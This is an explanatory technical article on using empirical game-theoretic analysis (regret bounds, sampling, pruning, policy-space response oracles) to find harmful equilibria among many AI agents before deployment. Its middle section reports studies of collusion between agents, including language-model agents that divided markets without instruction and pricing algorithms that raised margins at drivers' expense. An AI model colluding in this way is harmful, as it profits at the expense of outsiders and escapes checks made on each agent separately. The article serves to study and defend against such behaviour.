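# Empirical game-theoretic analysis for finding harmful equilibria among many AI agents

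## Games, equilibria and what makes an equilibrium harmful

Empirical game-theoretic analysis is a method for working out what self-interested agents will do together when their situation is too complicated to write down as equations and solve. An analyst builds a simulator, runs it with many combinations of agent behaviour, records how well each agent does, and applies game theory to the resulting table. Since the early 2000s, researchers have used the method to study auctions, financial markets, poker and computer security. The simulated agents can be hand-written trading rules, policies learned through reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), or language models with tools. The method matters for AI safety because analysts might also use it to find, before anyone deploys the agents, patterns of behaviour that benefit the agents but harm other people.

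### Regret and Nash equilibrium

Game theorists call the participants in a game players, or more commonly agents when they are AI systems. Each agent follows a strategy, which is a rule for how it behaves in any situation it may meet. "Bid half of what the item is worth" is a strategy, and so is a language model together with its prompt and tools. A strategy profile lists one strategy for each agent and determines each agent's payoff, a number that measures how well the agent achieves its own objective, such as profit or reward.

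An agent can also randomise by playing a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each available strategy. Its payoff is the probability-weighted average of their payoffs. Some games have no equilibrium unless agents randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, any predictable choice loses to some reply, and in the only equilibrium both players choose each option with probability one third.

Now hold everyone else's strategies fixed and ask what a single agent could do best. The answer is that agent's best response, and the gap between what the best response would earn and what the agent earns now is its regret. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of the field, define the regret of agent *i* in a profile σ as

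$$\epsilon_i(\sigma) = \max_{s \in S_i} \big[\, u_i(s, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma) \,\big]$$

where $u_i$ is the agent's payoff, $S_i$ the set of strategies open to it, and $\sigma_{-i}$ what all the others are doing. The maximum runs over unmixed strategies only, which loses nothing: a mixture earns an average of what its components earn, so it cannot beat the best of them. The regret of the whole profile, ε(σ), is the largest regret of any agent in it.

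A Nash equilibrium is a profile with zero regret, meaning every agent is playing a best response to the others. Simulated payoffs are noisy and regret is rarely exactly zero, so analysts mostly work with the epsilon-equilibrium, a profile in which no agent could gain more than a small amount ε by changing only its own strategy.

Zero regret means only that no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. Two agents that change together might still both gain. The condition also does not specify how the agents would reach the profile, and it assumes that they choose independently. Correlated equilibrium relaxes this last assumption by letting agents act on private recommendations from a common source.

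### Why agents that pass their tests can settle into a harmful pattern

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers mostly build and test AI systems one at a time, although the systems will increasingly interact in use. Their driving experiment shows a simple failure that such testing can miss. They fine-tuned one language model on the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian convention of pulling to the left. This pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for a pair without the fine-tuning, even though each convention works well among drivers who share it.

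This outcome is bad and has high regret, because both drivers want the ambulance to get through and either could fix the problem alone by switching sides. The operator of either model has a strong reason to retrain it once the failures are discovered.

Compare the German petrol market, where many stations adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Assad and colleagues, who found that adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed. Drivers paid for that, and the stations collected it. It is hard to see which station would have wanted to go back. (Margins alone cannot establish that the prices were an equilibrium in the strict sense; that would take knowledge of what each station could have earned by pricing differently.)

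A harmful equilibrium therefore deserves more attention than a passing bad outcome. In the driving case, self-interest pushes drivers towards fixing the problem. At an equilibrium, an operator who retrains one agent to perform better will find nothing to improve, so the pattern persists until somebody changes the payoffs, the rules, or the behaviour of several agents at once.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, neither able to reach a forbidden capability alone, can reach it when they combine. In its small counterexample, one agent holds capability A, the other holds B, and the forbidden capability C needs both, so checking each agent separately will never reveal C. But the theorem doesn't establish whether the agents would have any reason to combine. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that collusion and conflict between agents result from utility maximisation rather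 than malfunctions, and that under certain conditions agents will inevitably drift towards such behaviour whatever their safety training. The second claim seems too strong as a general statement, since safety training may change what an agent in effect maximises, and therefore its payoffs. Equilibrium analysis lets an analyst check, for given agents and payoffs, whether any agent would gain by abandoning the collusion or conflict.

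The evidence on language models is only suggestive. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) cites an experiment in which language-model agents in Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce, learned to divide markets between them without being told to collude. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which a group's members act can greatly change the group's outcome, even when all of them have the same normative instructions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which brings together several such studies, acknowledges that none of them establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies do support the claim that agents' good behaviour when tested separately is a poor guide to their behaviour in a group.

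### Measuring harm separately from payoffs

Regret is a statement about the agents' own payoffs. If the people who suffer are not players, nothing in the definition of equilibrium registers them, and the analyst has to measure the damage separately. A harm measure is a number that the analyst computes from each simulation run to score damage to people or systems, and it never enters the payoffs. Write H(σ) for its average over runs of the profile σ. A harmful equilibrium is then a profile that meets two conditions together:

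$$\epsilon(\sigma) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad H(\sigma) > \tau$$

Choosing the threshold τ, like choosing what counts as damage, is a value judgement on which game theory provides no guidance.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores language models on their choices in two-player games, follows the old distinction between stability and goodness. It treats Nash equilibrium as a notion of stability and scores welfare separately, because a stable outcome can be bad for the players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but when both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The benchmark's welfare scores combine only the two players' payoffs, so they capture harm to the players but not harm to outsiders.

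### An illustration with ten agents

In this invented game, ten agents each choose where to get their data. An agent that uses an independent source gets a payoff of 3, whatever the others do. An agent that uses a shared feed gets 1, plus 0.4 for each *other* agent that uses it, perhaps because agents that read the same data find it easier to deal with one another. When the feed is wrong, all its users make the same mistake at the same moment, and outsiders bear the harm. The harm equals the square of the number of agents on the feed.

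| Agents on the feed | Payoff on the feed | Payoff off the feed | Total payoff | Regret | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 3 | 26.8 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 30 | 0.4 | 36 |
| 9 | 4.2 | 3 | 40.8 | 1.6 | 81 |
| 10 | 4.6 | – | 46 | 0 | 100 |
| Each with probability 5/9 | 3 (average) | 3 | 30 (average) | 0 | 33.3 (average) |

If all ten agents are independent, one that moves to the feed finds nobody else there and earns 1 instead of 3. No agent gains by moving, so this is an equilibrium, and it causes no harm. If all ten share the feed, each earns 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.6, and an agent that leaves earns only 3. This is also an equilibrium, with harm of 100.

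There is also an equilibrium in which every agent randomises. An agent will randomise only if both options have the same expected payoff. If each of the nine others uses the feed with probability *p*, the feed's expected payoff is 1 + 0.4 × 9*p*, and setting this equal to 3 gives *p* = 5/9. The average harm is the variance of the number of agents using the feed plus the square of its mean, which comes to 33.3. In about 11% of runs, eight or more agents use the feed and the harm is at least 64.

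The game has only three equilibria: all ten agents use the feed, none do, or all ten mix with the same probability. An agent is indifferent when the other agents' probabilities of using the feed add up to 5. If *T* is the sum of all ten probabilities, an agent that mixes with probability *p* therefore requires *T* = 5 + *p*, which is between 5 and 6. An agent that always uses the feed requires *T* to be at least 6, and an agent that never uses it requires *T* to be at most 5. These ranges don't overlap, so either all ten agents always use the feed, all ten never use it, or all ten mix. If they mix, they all have the same *p* because *T* is the same for all of them.

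With a harm threshold of 50, the profile with nine agents on the feed is harmful but is not an equilibrium, because the one holdout would gain 1.6 by joining, which would increase the harm further. With four agents on the feed, each of them gains by leaving, and the harm falls to zero as they go. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent uses the feed 5/9 of the time. If every agent used it slightly more often, its payoff would rise above 3 and all of them would move to it, while slightly less use would lead them all to leave. A population that keeps adapting is therefore unlikely to stay at the mixed equilibrium, even though that equilibrium has zero regret.

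The agents do best in the harmful equilibrium. Their total payoff is 46 when everyone shares the feed and 30 in the other two equilibria, so an analyst who ranked equilibria by the agents' welfare would recommend all-shared. Hammond and colleagues define conflict, for agents whose goals differ, as any outcome that some agents could improve on without making another worse off. By that definition, the harmless all-independent equilibrium counts as the failure.

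Published work on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, is close to this example but differs on just that point. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled firms that screen job applicants and can use either their own judgement or a common algorithm. They showed that society can be worse off even when the common algorithm is more accurate than the firms' own judgement. Once the algorithm is available, each firm has reason to adopt it, but the only equilibrium left may be worse for the firms as a group than relying on their own, less accurate judgement.

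*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) generalised the model and proved that the price of anarchy, the ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare of the worst equilibrium, is at most 2. Decentralised choice therefore loses at most half of the achievable welfare, which the paper presents as good news, but the bound covers only the welfare that the model counts. In the ten-agent game, the same ratio computed on the agents' payoffs is 46 to 30, or about 1.5, which looks equally mild even though harm to outsiders ranges from 0 to 100.

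### From a formula to a simulator

A few lines of algebra give the equilibria of the ten-agent game because its payoffs come from a formula. A market full of trading agents has no such formula, only a program that can simulate it. Walsh and colleagues (2002) studied pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies. According to Wellman and colleagues, this was the first paper to advocate equilibrium analysis of games estimated from simulation. Wellman named the approach in *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2006), and his group at the University of Michigan developed it over the next two decades. Interest widened after *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) combined it with deep reinforcement learning in policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which train new strategies automatically.

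In empirical game-theoretic analysis, the analyst picks a few strategies, simulates profiles made from them, and averages the noisy payoffs into a table called the empirical game. The analyst then solves this game for equilibria and searches for strategies outside the table that would do better against the solution. If the search finds one, the analyst adds it to the table, simulates the missing entries, then solves the game and searches again. Harm can be measured in the same simulations as the payoffs, so recording it needs few extra simulations, if any.

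For the ten-agent game, the table would have eleven rows, one for each possible number of agents using the feed. But its equilibria would be equilibria only among the strategies included in the table. The full game that the simulator defines, called the base game, may allow many more strategies. Suppose it also allows an agent to use the feed and check it against a second source, with a payoff of 5 when the other nine use the feed unchecked. All-shared would then have a regret of 0.4 in the base game, and a harm of 100 that looked permanent might not last. Leaving out a strategy can also hide a harmful equilibrium. An analyst who left out the shared feed would find only the all-independent equilibrium and record no harm.

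## Estimating the game from simulation runs

### From simulator to payoff table

Wellman and colleagues illustrate how to build a payoff table with an auction in which three bidders compete for three goods sold one after another. Each run randomly draws how much the goods are worth to each bidder. In every round the bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins the good and pays its own bid. Each strategy is to bid a fixed fraction of how much the next good would add to the value of what the bidder has already won. The analyst allows fractions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Lower bids win less often but leave more profit on each win.

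Three bidders with three choices each make 27 profiles, but only ten are distinct because the game is symmetric. The bidders are interchangeable, and a bidder's payoff depends only on its own fraction and how many of the others use each fraction. Wellman and colleagues ran each distinct profile 10,000 times and averaged the payoffs. The result is a heuristic payoff table, in which each row lists how many agents use each strategy in one profile and what each of those strategies earns. The last column below adds each profile's regret, calculated from the payoffs.

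| Bidders using each fraction | Payoff at 0.3 | Payoff at 0.5 | Payoff at 0.7 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three at 0.3 | 51.5 | – | – | 0 |
| Two at 0.3, one at 0.5 | 44.7 | 44.2 | – | 7.3 |
| Two at 0.3, one at 0.7 | 39.8 | – | 28.9 | 22.6 |
| One at 0.3, two at 0.5 | 36.9 | 40.9 | – | 3.8 |
| One at each fraction | 32.0 | 37.6 | 27.0 | 17.7 |
| One at 0.3, two at 0.7 | 28.0 | – | 25.6 | 14.2 |
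| Three at 0.5 | – | 36.8 | – | 0.1 |
| Two at 0.5, one at 0.7 | – | 33.3 | 25.6 | 11.3 |
| One at 0.5, two at 0.7 | – | 29.9 | 23.9 | 9.4 |
| Three at 0.7 | – | – | 22.0 | 7.9 |

We find a profile's regret by comparing its row with the rows that differ by one bidder's choice. If all three bid 0.3, each earns 51.5. A bidder that switches to 0.5 earns 44.2 (second row), and one that switches to 0.7 earns 28.9 (third row). Nobody gains by switching, so the profile has zero regret and is an equilibrium. It is the only one, because bidding 0.7 earns less than bidding 0.3 whatever the other two do, and once 0.7 is ruled out, the same is true of bidding 0.5.

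The seller isn't a player in this game, so the table has no column for revenue. An analyst who cared about the seller would record revenue in every run and add a column for its average, as with any harm measure. In three of the rows, the analyst can calculate revenue from the payoffs. When everyone bids 0.3, the winners pay 30% of the value they receive and keep 70%. They keep 154.5 in total, so the seller gets about 66. When everyone bids 0.5, the seller gets as much as the bidders keep, about 110. The equilibrium is good for the bidders and bad for the seller.

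### Sampling error and spurious equilibria

Each number in such a table is an average over a limited number of random runs, so it will differ somewhat from the true average. The true game is the table that unlimited runs of the same strategies would produce.

Small estimation errors can change which equilibria the analysis finds. If all three bidders bid 0.5, each earns 36.8, and one that switches to 0.3 earns 36.9. Only that gap of 0.1 prevents a second equilibrium, in which the seller receives 110 instead of 66. If a bidder's payoff had a standard deviation of 20 from run to run (an invented figure), the average of 10,000 runs would have a standard error of 0.2, twice the gap.

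Wellman and colleagues call an equilibrium of the empirical game spurious if it is not an equilibrium of the true game. They borrow two measures from the study of search engines. Recall is the share of the true game's equilibria that also appear in the empirical game, and precision is the share of the empirical game's equilibria that are also equilibria of the true game. In a search for harmful equilibria, poor recall is worse than poor precision, because more simulation can clear up false alarms, but an analyst who misses a harmful equilibrium doesn't know to look for it.

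To show the effect, they generated 100 random auction games in which three bidders competed for four goods and each chose a fraction of 0, 0.5 or 1. Each bidder drew its values from its own distribution, so all 27 profiles were distinct. They estimated every game from 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 runs per profile, recorded which profiles passed as approximate equilibria, and compared the results with estimates from 10,000 runs. Many spurious equilibria appeared at 100 runs, and the number fell steadily as the runs increased. This was partly because they tolerated more regret when there were fewer runs, to avoid rejecting real equilibria, and the looser test also accepted more false ones.

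How fast precision improves also depends on the game. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (Cousins, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined eight classes of generated games, with 100 games in each. In random zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, lowering the tolerated regret removed the spurious equilibria gradually. In two other classes, they all disappeared at once when the tolerance fell below a cutoff. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of game the simulator defines can't tell in advance how much accuracy is enough.

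### A guarantee that covers every equilibrium

If the analyst can bound the error in the payoffs, a bound on the error in the equilibria follows. Suppose that every estimated payoff lies within ε of its true value. Then every equilibrium of the true game has regret of at most 2ε in the empirical game, and every profile with regret of at most 2ε in the empirical game has regret of at most 4ε in the true one. Writing $E_r$ for the set of profiles with regret of at most *r*,

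$$E_0(\text{true}) \subseteq E_{2\epsilon}(\text{empirical}) \subseteq E_{4\epsilon}(\text{true})$$

Tuyls and colleagues (2020) proved the left-hand part, which amounts to perfect recall. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019) proved both parts in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*.

The proof is short. Write $u_i$ for agent *i*'s true payoff and $\hat u_i$ for the estimate. What the agent appears to gain by switching to strategy *s* is a difference between two estimated payoffs, and each of them is off by at most ε, so

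$$\hat u_i(s, \sigma_{-i}) - \hat u_i(\sigma) \;\le\; u_i(s, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma) + 2\epsilon$$

The inequality also holds with the true and estimated payoffs exchanged, so a profile's regret differs between the two games by at most 2ε. A true equilibrium has zero regret, so its empirical regret is at most 2ε. In turn, any profile with empirical regret of at most 2ε has true regret of at most 4ε. The same bounds apply to mixed profiles, because their payoffs are weighted averages of the table's entries, and averaging errors of at most ε gives an error of at most ε.

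The same reasoning gives a rule for harm. Suppose the harm averages are accurate to within η. If every profile with empirical regret of up to 2ε has an estimated harm of at most τ − η, then no equilibrium of the true game has harm above τ. To establish this, a safety analyst has to check all profiles with regret up to 2ε, including mixed ones, and finding the most harmful of them is a hard search problem. Finding one harmless equilibrium of the empirical game is not enough, because others may be harmful. The result covers only the strategies in the table.

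### How many runs the guarantee takes

Tuyls and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average of bounded random numbers can stray from its true value. Let *c* be the range of a payoff (the largest value it can take minus the smallest), |Γ| the number of payoffs in the table and δ the acceptable probability of failure. To have every payoff within ε at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to run each profile

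$$m \ge \frac{c^2 \ln(2|\Gamma|/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

times. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. The logarithm is the price of making many estimates together: one estimate with a 5% chance of being badly off is tolerable, but in a table with thousands of them some almost certainly will be. The price is modest. Going from 18 payoffs to 1.8 million less than triples the runs per profile, though the number of profiles to run grows much faster as agents are added.

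The auction table has 18 payoffs. Even if they ranged over only 100 points, 10,000 runs per profile would guarantee an error of at most about 1.8, at 95% confidence. Settling whether all three bidding 0.5 is an equilibrium requires an error below 0.05, which by this formula takes about 13 million runs per profile.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which payoffs keep jumping between the two ends of their range. Most simulators are less erratic. Bennett's inequality also takes account of the variance, and with *v* as the largest variance of any payoff in the table it brings the requirement down to

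$$m \ge 2 \ln\!\frac{2|\Gamma|}{\delta} \left( \frac{c}{3\epsilon} + \frac{v}{\epsilon^2} \right)$$

With the invented standard deviation of 20, *v* is 400, and the number of runs needed falls from 13 million to about 2.1 million. When Wellman and colleagues compared the two bounds on four small auctions, Bennett's needed far fewer runs where the variance was low and only slightly more where it was high. Analysts seldom know the variance beforehand, but Cousins and colleagues derived a version of Bennett's bound that estimates it from the same runs, though its constants are somewhat larger.

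The same formulas bound the error in a harm measure, with *c* now the range of the harm score. Adding ten harm averages to the auction's 18 payoffs would raise the Hoeffding requirement by only about 7% if harm needed no more accuracy, relative to its range, than payoffs do. Rare disasters do need more, because the range is huge and nearly all runs score zero. If a disaster happens in one run out of 10,000, there is about a 37% chance that 10,000 runs of the profile will miss it, leaving a harm average of zero alongside reliable payoff estimates.

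### Spending fewer runs

Control variates remove some of the noise in simulation results by correcting for luck that the analyst can observe. Wellman and colleagues describe a trading competition in which simulated computer manufacturers bought parts and sold finished machines over a simulated year. One run took seven hours of processor time, and much of a manufacturer's profit depended on consumer demand, which varied by chance. The analysts fitted a straight line relating profit to demand. Since they knew the average level of demand, they could adjust each strategy's average profit for unusually high or low demand in its runs. This reduced the amount of simulation needed by up to 50%.

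Analysts can also save runs by sampling some profiles more than others. In progressive sampling with pruning, the analyst runs every profile in batches, recalculates an error bound for each payoff after every batch, and stops running a profile once its payoffs are accurate enough, so noisier profiles get more runs. Cousins and colleagues proved that this keeps the accuracy guarantee for the whole payoff table. In their experiments, pruning saved many runs when most payoffs had a variance well below the maximum, but very few when most were close to it. On three-player congestion games, where the payoff from using a shared facility depends on how many players use it, pruning used fewer simulator runs than sampling every profile equally, even when the equal-sampling method was given the largest variance in advance. But it used more independent draws of the random conditions, such as bidders'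 values, which matters if each draw comes from expensive market research.

An analyst can also stop simulating profiles that are clearly not equilibria. Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald proposed this method, called regret pruning, in 2020 and claimed that it preserved the containment result for pure (unmixed) equilibria. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald, 2022) gives a counterexample with a single choice between two strategies whose true values are 2 and 1. With a target error ε of 0.2, the algorithm can stop sampling the worse strategy early, when its estimate is 1.45, and later estimate the better one at 1.8. The worse strategy then has an estimated regret of 0.35, which is within 2ε (0.4), but its true regret is 1, which exceeds the 4ε (0.8) that the containment result allows.

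Mishra and colleagues fixed the rule by requiring stronger evidence before pruning a profile, and added a version that covers mixed equilibria with slightly looser guarantees. Combining regret-based and accuracy-based pruning took up to 50% fewer simulator runs than accuracy-based pruning alone.

Both kinds of pruning are based only on payoffs, so a profile can be dropped while its harm average is still rough. This affects the harm estimate for a mixed equilibrium, which averages over profiles that are not themselves equilibria. In the ten-agent data-feed game, for example, agents that randomise will sometimes end up with nine of the ten on the feed, a profile with high regret and a harm of 81. An analyst who prunes should keep running a profile until its harm average is accurate as well.

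### Estimating the error after the fact

The guarantees above hold for any game with the given range and variance, so they usually overstate the uncertainty for a particular game. Wiedenbeck and colleagues (2014) proposed estimating the uncertainty from the recorded runs by bootstrapping. For each profile, the analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the recorded payoffs, with replacement, and averages each sample to make a new payoff table. The analyst then computes the regret of the original solution in the new table, and repeats the procedure many times to see how much that regret varies.

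Wellman and colleagues tried this on an auction with two bidders, two goods and two possible bid fractions, 0.3 and 0.7, which was small enough that they could also work out the true game exactly. They estimated the game from 20 runs per profile. In the empirical game's symmetric equilibrium, each bidder bids 0.3 with probability 0.35 and 0.7 otherwise. Bennett's inequality guarantees that the estimated payoffs are within about 5.63 of the true ones, which is nearly useless at the scale of this game, and Hoeffding's would give about 10. Across 50 resampled tables, the solution's regret averaged 0.24 and its 95% level was 0.72, while its true regret was 0.01.

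Wiedenbeck and colleagues found that bootstrapped regret often matched true regret well. But the method has no guarantee, and Areyan Viqueria and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct cases where its estimates are too optimistic, for example when payoffs are skewed or contain outliers. Harm scores will often have these properties. If no recorded run contains the disaster, no resampled table will either, and the bootstrap will give an estimate of zero harm with no uncertainty. It seems reasonable to use bootstrapping for payoffs and explicit bounds for harm.

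### Confirming a candidate in an incomplete table

With many agents or strategies, the analyst cannot simulate every profile. But checking a single candidate requires far fewer profiles than the full table, because regret depends only on the candidate and the profiles that one agent can reach by switching. Ten interchangeable agents with five strategies have 1,001 possible profiles. If all ten use the same strategy in the candidate, four deviations are enough to confirm it, one for each alternative strategy, and one can be enough to refute it. In the auction, each bidder earns 22.0 when all three bid 0.7, but a bidder who drops to 0.3 earns 28.0, so this single deviation refutes the candidate.

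Testing a mixed candidate takes more simulation than testing a pure one, because the analyst needs every profile that the mixture can produce and every profile that one agent could reach by deviating from those. In the ten-agent data-feed game, suppose agents can also check the feed against a second source. Testing the all-shared equilibrium against this strategy requires one new profile, in which nine agents use the unchecked feed and one checks it. Testing the mixed equilibrium requires ten new profiles, because anywhere from zero to nine of the other agents may use the unchecked feed.

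Jordan and colleagues (2008) built a search algorithm on this principle and called it minimum-regret-first search. For each profile already simulated, the algorithm records the largest gain from deviating found so far, which is a lower bound on the profile's regret. It picks the profile with the lowest bound and simulates one of its untested deviations. If the gain from that deviation exceeds the bound, the bound rises and the search may move to another profile. Once the search has tested all of a profile's deviations, the bound equals the profile's actual regret. According to Wellman and colleagues, the search typically confirms a low-regret profile after simulating a small fraction of the table.

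For mixed equilibria, the analyst can find candidates by solving each part of the table that is complete for some subset of the strategies. The analyst then simulates the missing deviations from each candidate to confirm or refute it. If every candidate is refuted, the analyst adds a deviation that beat one of them to that candidate's subset, simulates the new rows and solves again. In the worst case, this fills the whole table. Wellman and colleagues give an example with three agents and three strategies in which all rows but one are known, yet no equilibrium is confirmed, because the only one mixes all three strategies and depends on the missing row.

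These searches treat each simulated payoff as exact. If payoffs are accurate only to within ε, a candidate with an estimated regret of *r* after all its deviations have been evaluated may have a true regret as high as *r* + 2ε. A deviation proves that a candidate is not an exact equilibrium only if the estimated gain from deviating exceeds 2ε.

An incomplete table can prove that a harmful equilibrium exists among the chosen strategies, often with little simulation. It is much weaker evidence that none exists, because the search normally stops when it has confirmed one equilibrium and has no other candidates to check. In the data-feed game, an analyst who starts with all ten agents independent needs only one more row, with a single agent on the feed, to confirm that no agent gains by switching. The search could stop after those two of the eleven rows, with a recorded harm of at most 1, and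 never run the profile in which all ten agents share the feed and the harm is 100.

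## Training new strategies with policy-space response oracles

An analyst who lists strategies by hand can find equilibria only among behaviours that somebody thought of. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) extend the list automatically by training each new strategy to do well against the solution of the current payoff table.

### The double oracle method

PSRO grew out of the double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003. They modeled planning against an adversary as a two-player zero-sum game with too many strategies to list. Their method starts with a few strategies for each player and finds a Nash equilibrium of that small game. It then calls an oracle, a procedure that searches the full set of strategies for a best response to the opponent's equilibrium strategy. The method adds each player's best response to the small game and repeats the process.

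The method stops when neither player's best response earns more than the player already gets. Since the oracle searches every strategy in the full game, the equilibrium of the small game is then also an equilibrium of the full game.

Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors start with only Rock. The best response is Paper, so the method adds Paper. In the game with Rock and Paper, the equilibrium is for both to play Paper, and the best response to that is Scissors. With all three in the game, the equilibrium is to play each with equal probability, and no strategy beats that. The method saves no work here because the only equilibrium uses every strategy, but it saves a great deal when a game has millions of strategies and some equilibrium uses only a few.

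Others soon replaced the exact oracle with a learning algorithm. According to Wellman and colleagues, Phelps and colleagues (2006) were the first to do this in empirical game-theoretic analysis. They used genetic search to find bidding strategies for a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both post prices. Schvartzman and Wellman (2009) used reinforcement learning in similar markets. These methods produced strategies that outperformed earlier hand-written ones.

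### The PSRO loop

The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways in which PSRO generalises the double oracle method. The new strategy can train against a profile other than a Nash equilibrium, the oracle can be approximate, and the payoffs can come from simulation. A rule called the meta-strategy solver picks the profile to train against.

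The inputs are a simulator, a starting set of strategies for each agent, a meta-strategy solver, a response oracle, a regret threshold and a limit on the number of rounds. Lanctot and colleagues start each agent with a single policy that chooses actions uniformly at random.

1. Simulate every profile made from the starting strategies, and record the average payoffs in a table. Record the average harm in the same runs.
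2. Apply the meta-strategy solver to the table. The result is a target profile σ, which gives each agent a mixture over its existing strategies.
3. For each agent *i*, train a new strategy while the others stick to the target. At the start of each training episode, draw a strategy for every other agent from its mixture, play the episode, and adjust the new strategy to raise agent *i*'s payoff.
4. Add each agent's new strategy to its set, and simulate the profiles that are missing from the table.
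5. Stop if no agent's new strategy gained more than the threshold, or if the loop has reached its limit on rounds. Otherwise return to step 2.
6. Solve the final table for equilibria, and report the estimated regret and harm of each.

The threshold test in step 5 is valid only if the target was an equilibrium of the table. With any other target, the analyst has to train a separate set of responses against the table's equilibrium to estimate that equilibrium's regret.

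Training one agent at a time in step 3 makes learning much easier. When several agents learn together, each faces opponents that keep changing. In PSRO the opponents' mixtures stay fixed during training, so the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and any reinforcement learning algorithm will do. The oracle can also be something other than reinforcement learning, such as a search over prompts or programs when the agents are language models.

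### Choosing what to train against

Lanctot and colleagues showed that several older methods are the same loop with different meta-strategy solvers. Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors have Rock and Paper so far. The table shows what each solver would choose as the target and which strategy an exact oracle would then return.

| Meta-strategy solver | Target | Best response |
|---|---|---|
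| Nash | All Paper | Scissors |
| Latest strategy only | All Paper | Scissors |
| Uniform | Half Rock, half Paper | Paper |
| Projected replicator dynamics, with a 10% floor | 10% Rock, 90% Paper | Scissors |
| Minimum-regret profile | One third Rock, two thirds Paper | Paper or Scissors (tied) |

With the Nash solver, PSRO is the double oracle method with learned responses. It concentrates training on the opponents in the current solution, so the new strategy may learn nothing about others. Lanctot and colleagues argue that such responses overfit to one particular equilibrium in games with more than two players or with payoffs that don't sum to zero. They add that even in a two-player zero-sum game, the responses may play badly in situations that the equilibrium strategies never reach. Wellman and colleagues cite a simple auction game in which Jordan and colleagues (2010) got substantial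 speedups by adding random strategies.

Training against only the latest strategy is called iterated best response, or self-play when the agents are interchangeable. It needs no payoff table, but it can cycle through the same strategies. Once Scissors is added, the next strategy trains against Scissors alone, so the best response is Rock and the cycle repeats.

The uniform solver gives every existing strategy equal weight, which reproduces fictitious play, a 1951 method in which each player responds to the others' average past behaviour. Progress can be slow because old, weak strategies count as much as new ones. In the example, the oracle returns Paper, which the players already have. Adding this second copy shifts the target to two thirds Paper, against which Paper and Scissors tie, so the oracle may not return Scissors until the third addition.

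Projected replicator dynamics, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced, is a compromise. Replicator dynamics comes from evolutionary biology, where a type spreads if it does better than average. For a two-player game, let *x* be one player's mixture, *y* the opponent's and *A* the first player's payoff table. The probability of strategy *k* changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = x_k\big[(Ay)_k - x^{\top}Ay\big]$$

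The term in brackets is the payoff of strategy *k* minus the player's average payoff. The solver takes small steps in this direction for both players. Whenever a probability falls below a floor of γ divided by the number of strategies, the solver switches to the nearest mixture that satisfies the floor. With γ = 0.2 and two strategies, Rock keeps a probability of 10%, so the new strategy still trains against every old opponent. The mixture it trains against also changes less from one round to the next, so the new strategy is less likely to discard what the previous one learned.

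The last solver in the table picks the mixture of existing strategies that has the lowest regret in the base game, counting deviations to strategies that nobody has added yet. For a set of strategies *X*, this lowest regret is

$$R(X) = \min_{\sigma \in \Delta(X)} \epsilon(\sigma)$$

where Δ(*X*) contains every profile that mixes only strategies in *X*, and ε(σ) is regret in the base game. All Paper has a regret of 1 because Scissors beats it. Moving a third of the weight to Rock brings the regret down to one third. Finding this profile takes far more work than solving the table, because the analyst needs a best response for every mixture under consideration.

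According to Wellman and colleagues, nobody yet knows which solver is best for a given game.

### Why progress is not steady

Adding a strategy each round does not always lower the regret of the table's equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues give an example from Jordan and colleagues in which two interchangeable players each have four strategies. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 | Opponent plays 4 |
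|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Strategy 2** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Strategy 3** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Strategy 4** | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Suppose the analyst adds the strategies in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. With only strategy 1, both players earn 1, and a player that could switch to strategy 4 would earn 4, so the regret is 3. Strategy 2 always beats strategy 1, so once it is added, both players use it and earn 2. But a player that switched to strategy 4 would earn 6, so the regret rises to 4. After strategy 3 is added, both players earn 3, but switching to strategy 4 would earn a player 8, so the regret rises to 5. The regret falls to zero only when strategy 4 is added.

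An exact oracle would avoid this path. It would immediately return strategy 4, the best response to strategy 1, and adding that strategy would end the search. The slow path occurs only when the oracle returns small improvements, as a learning algorithm might.

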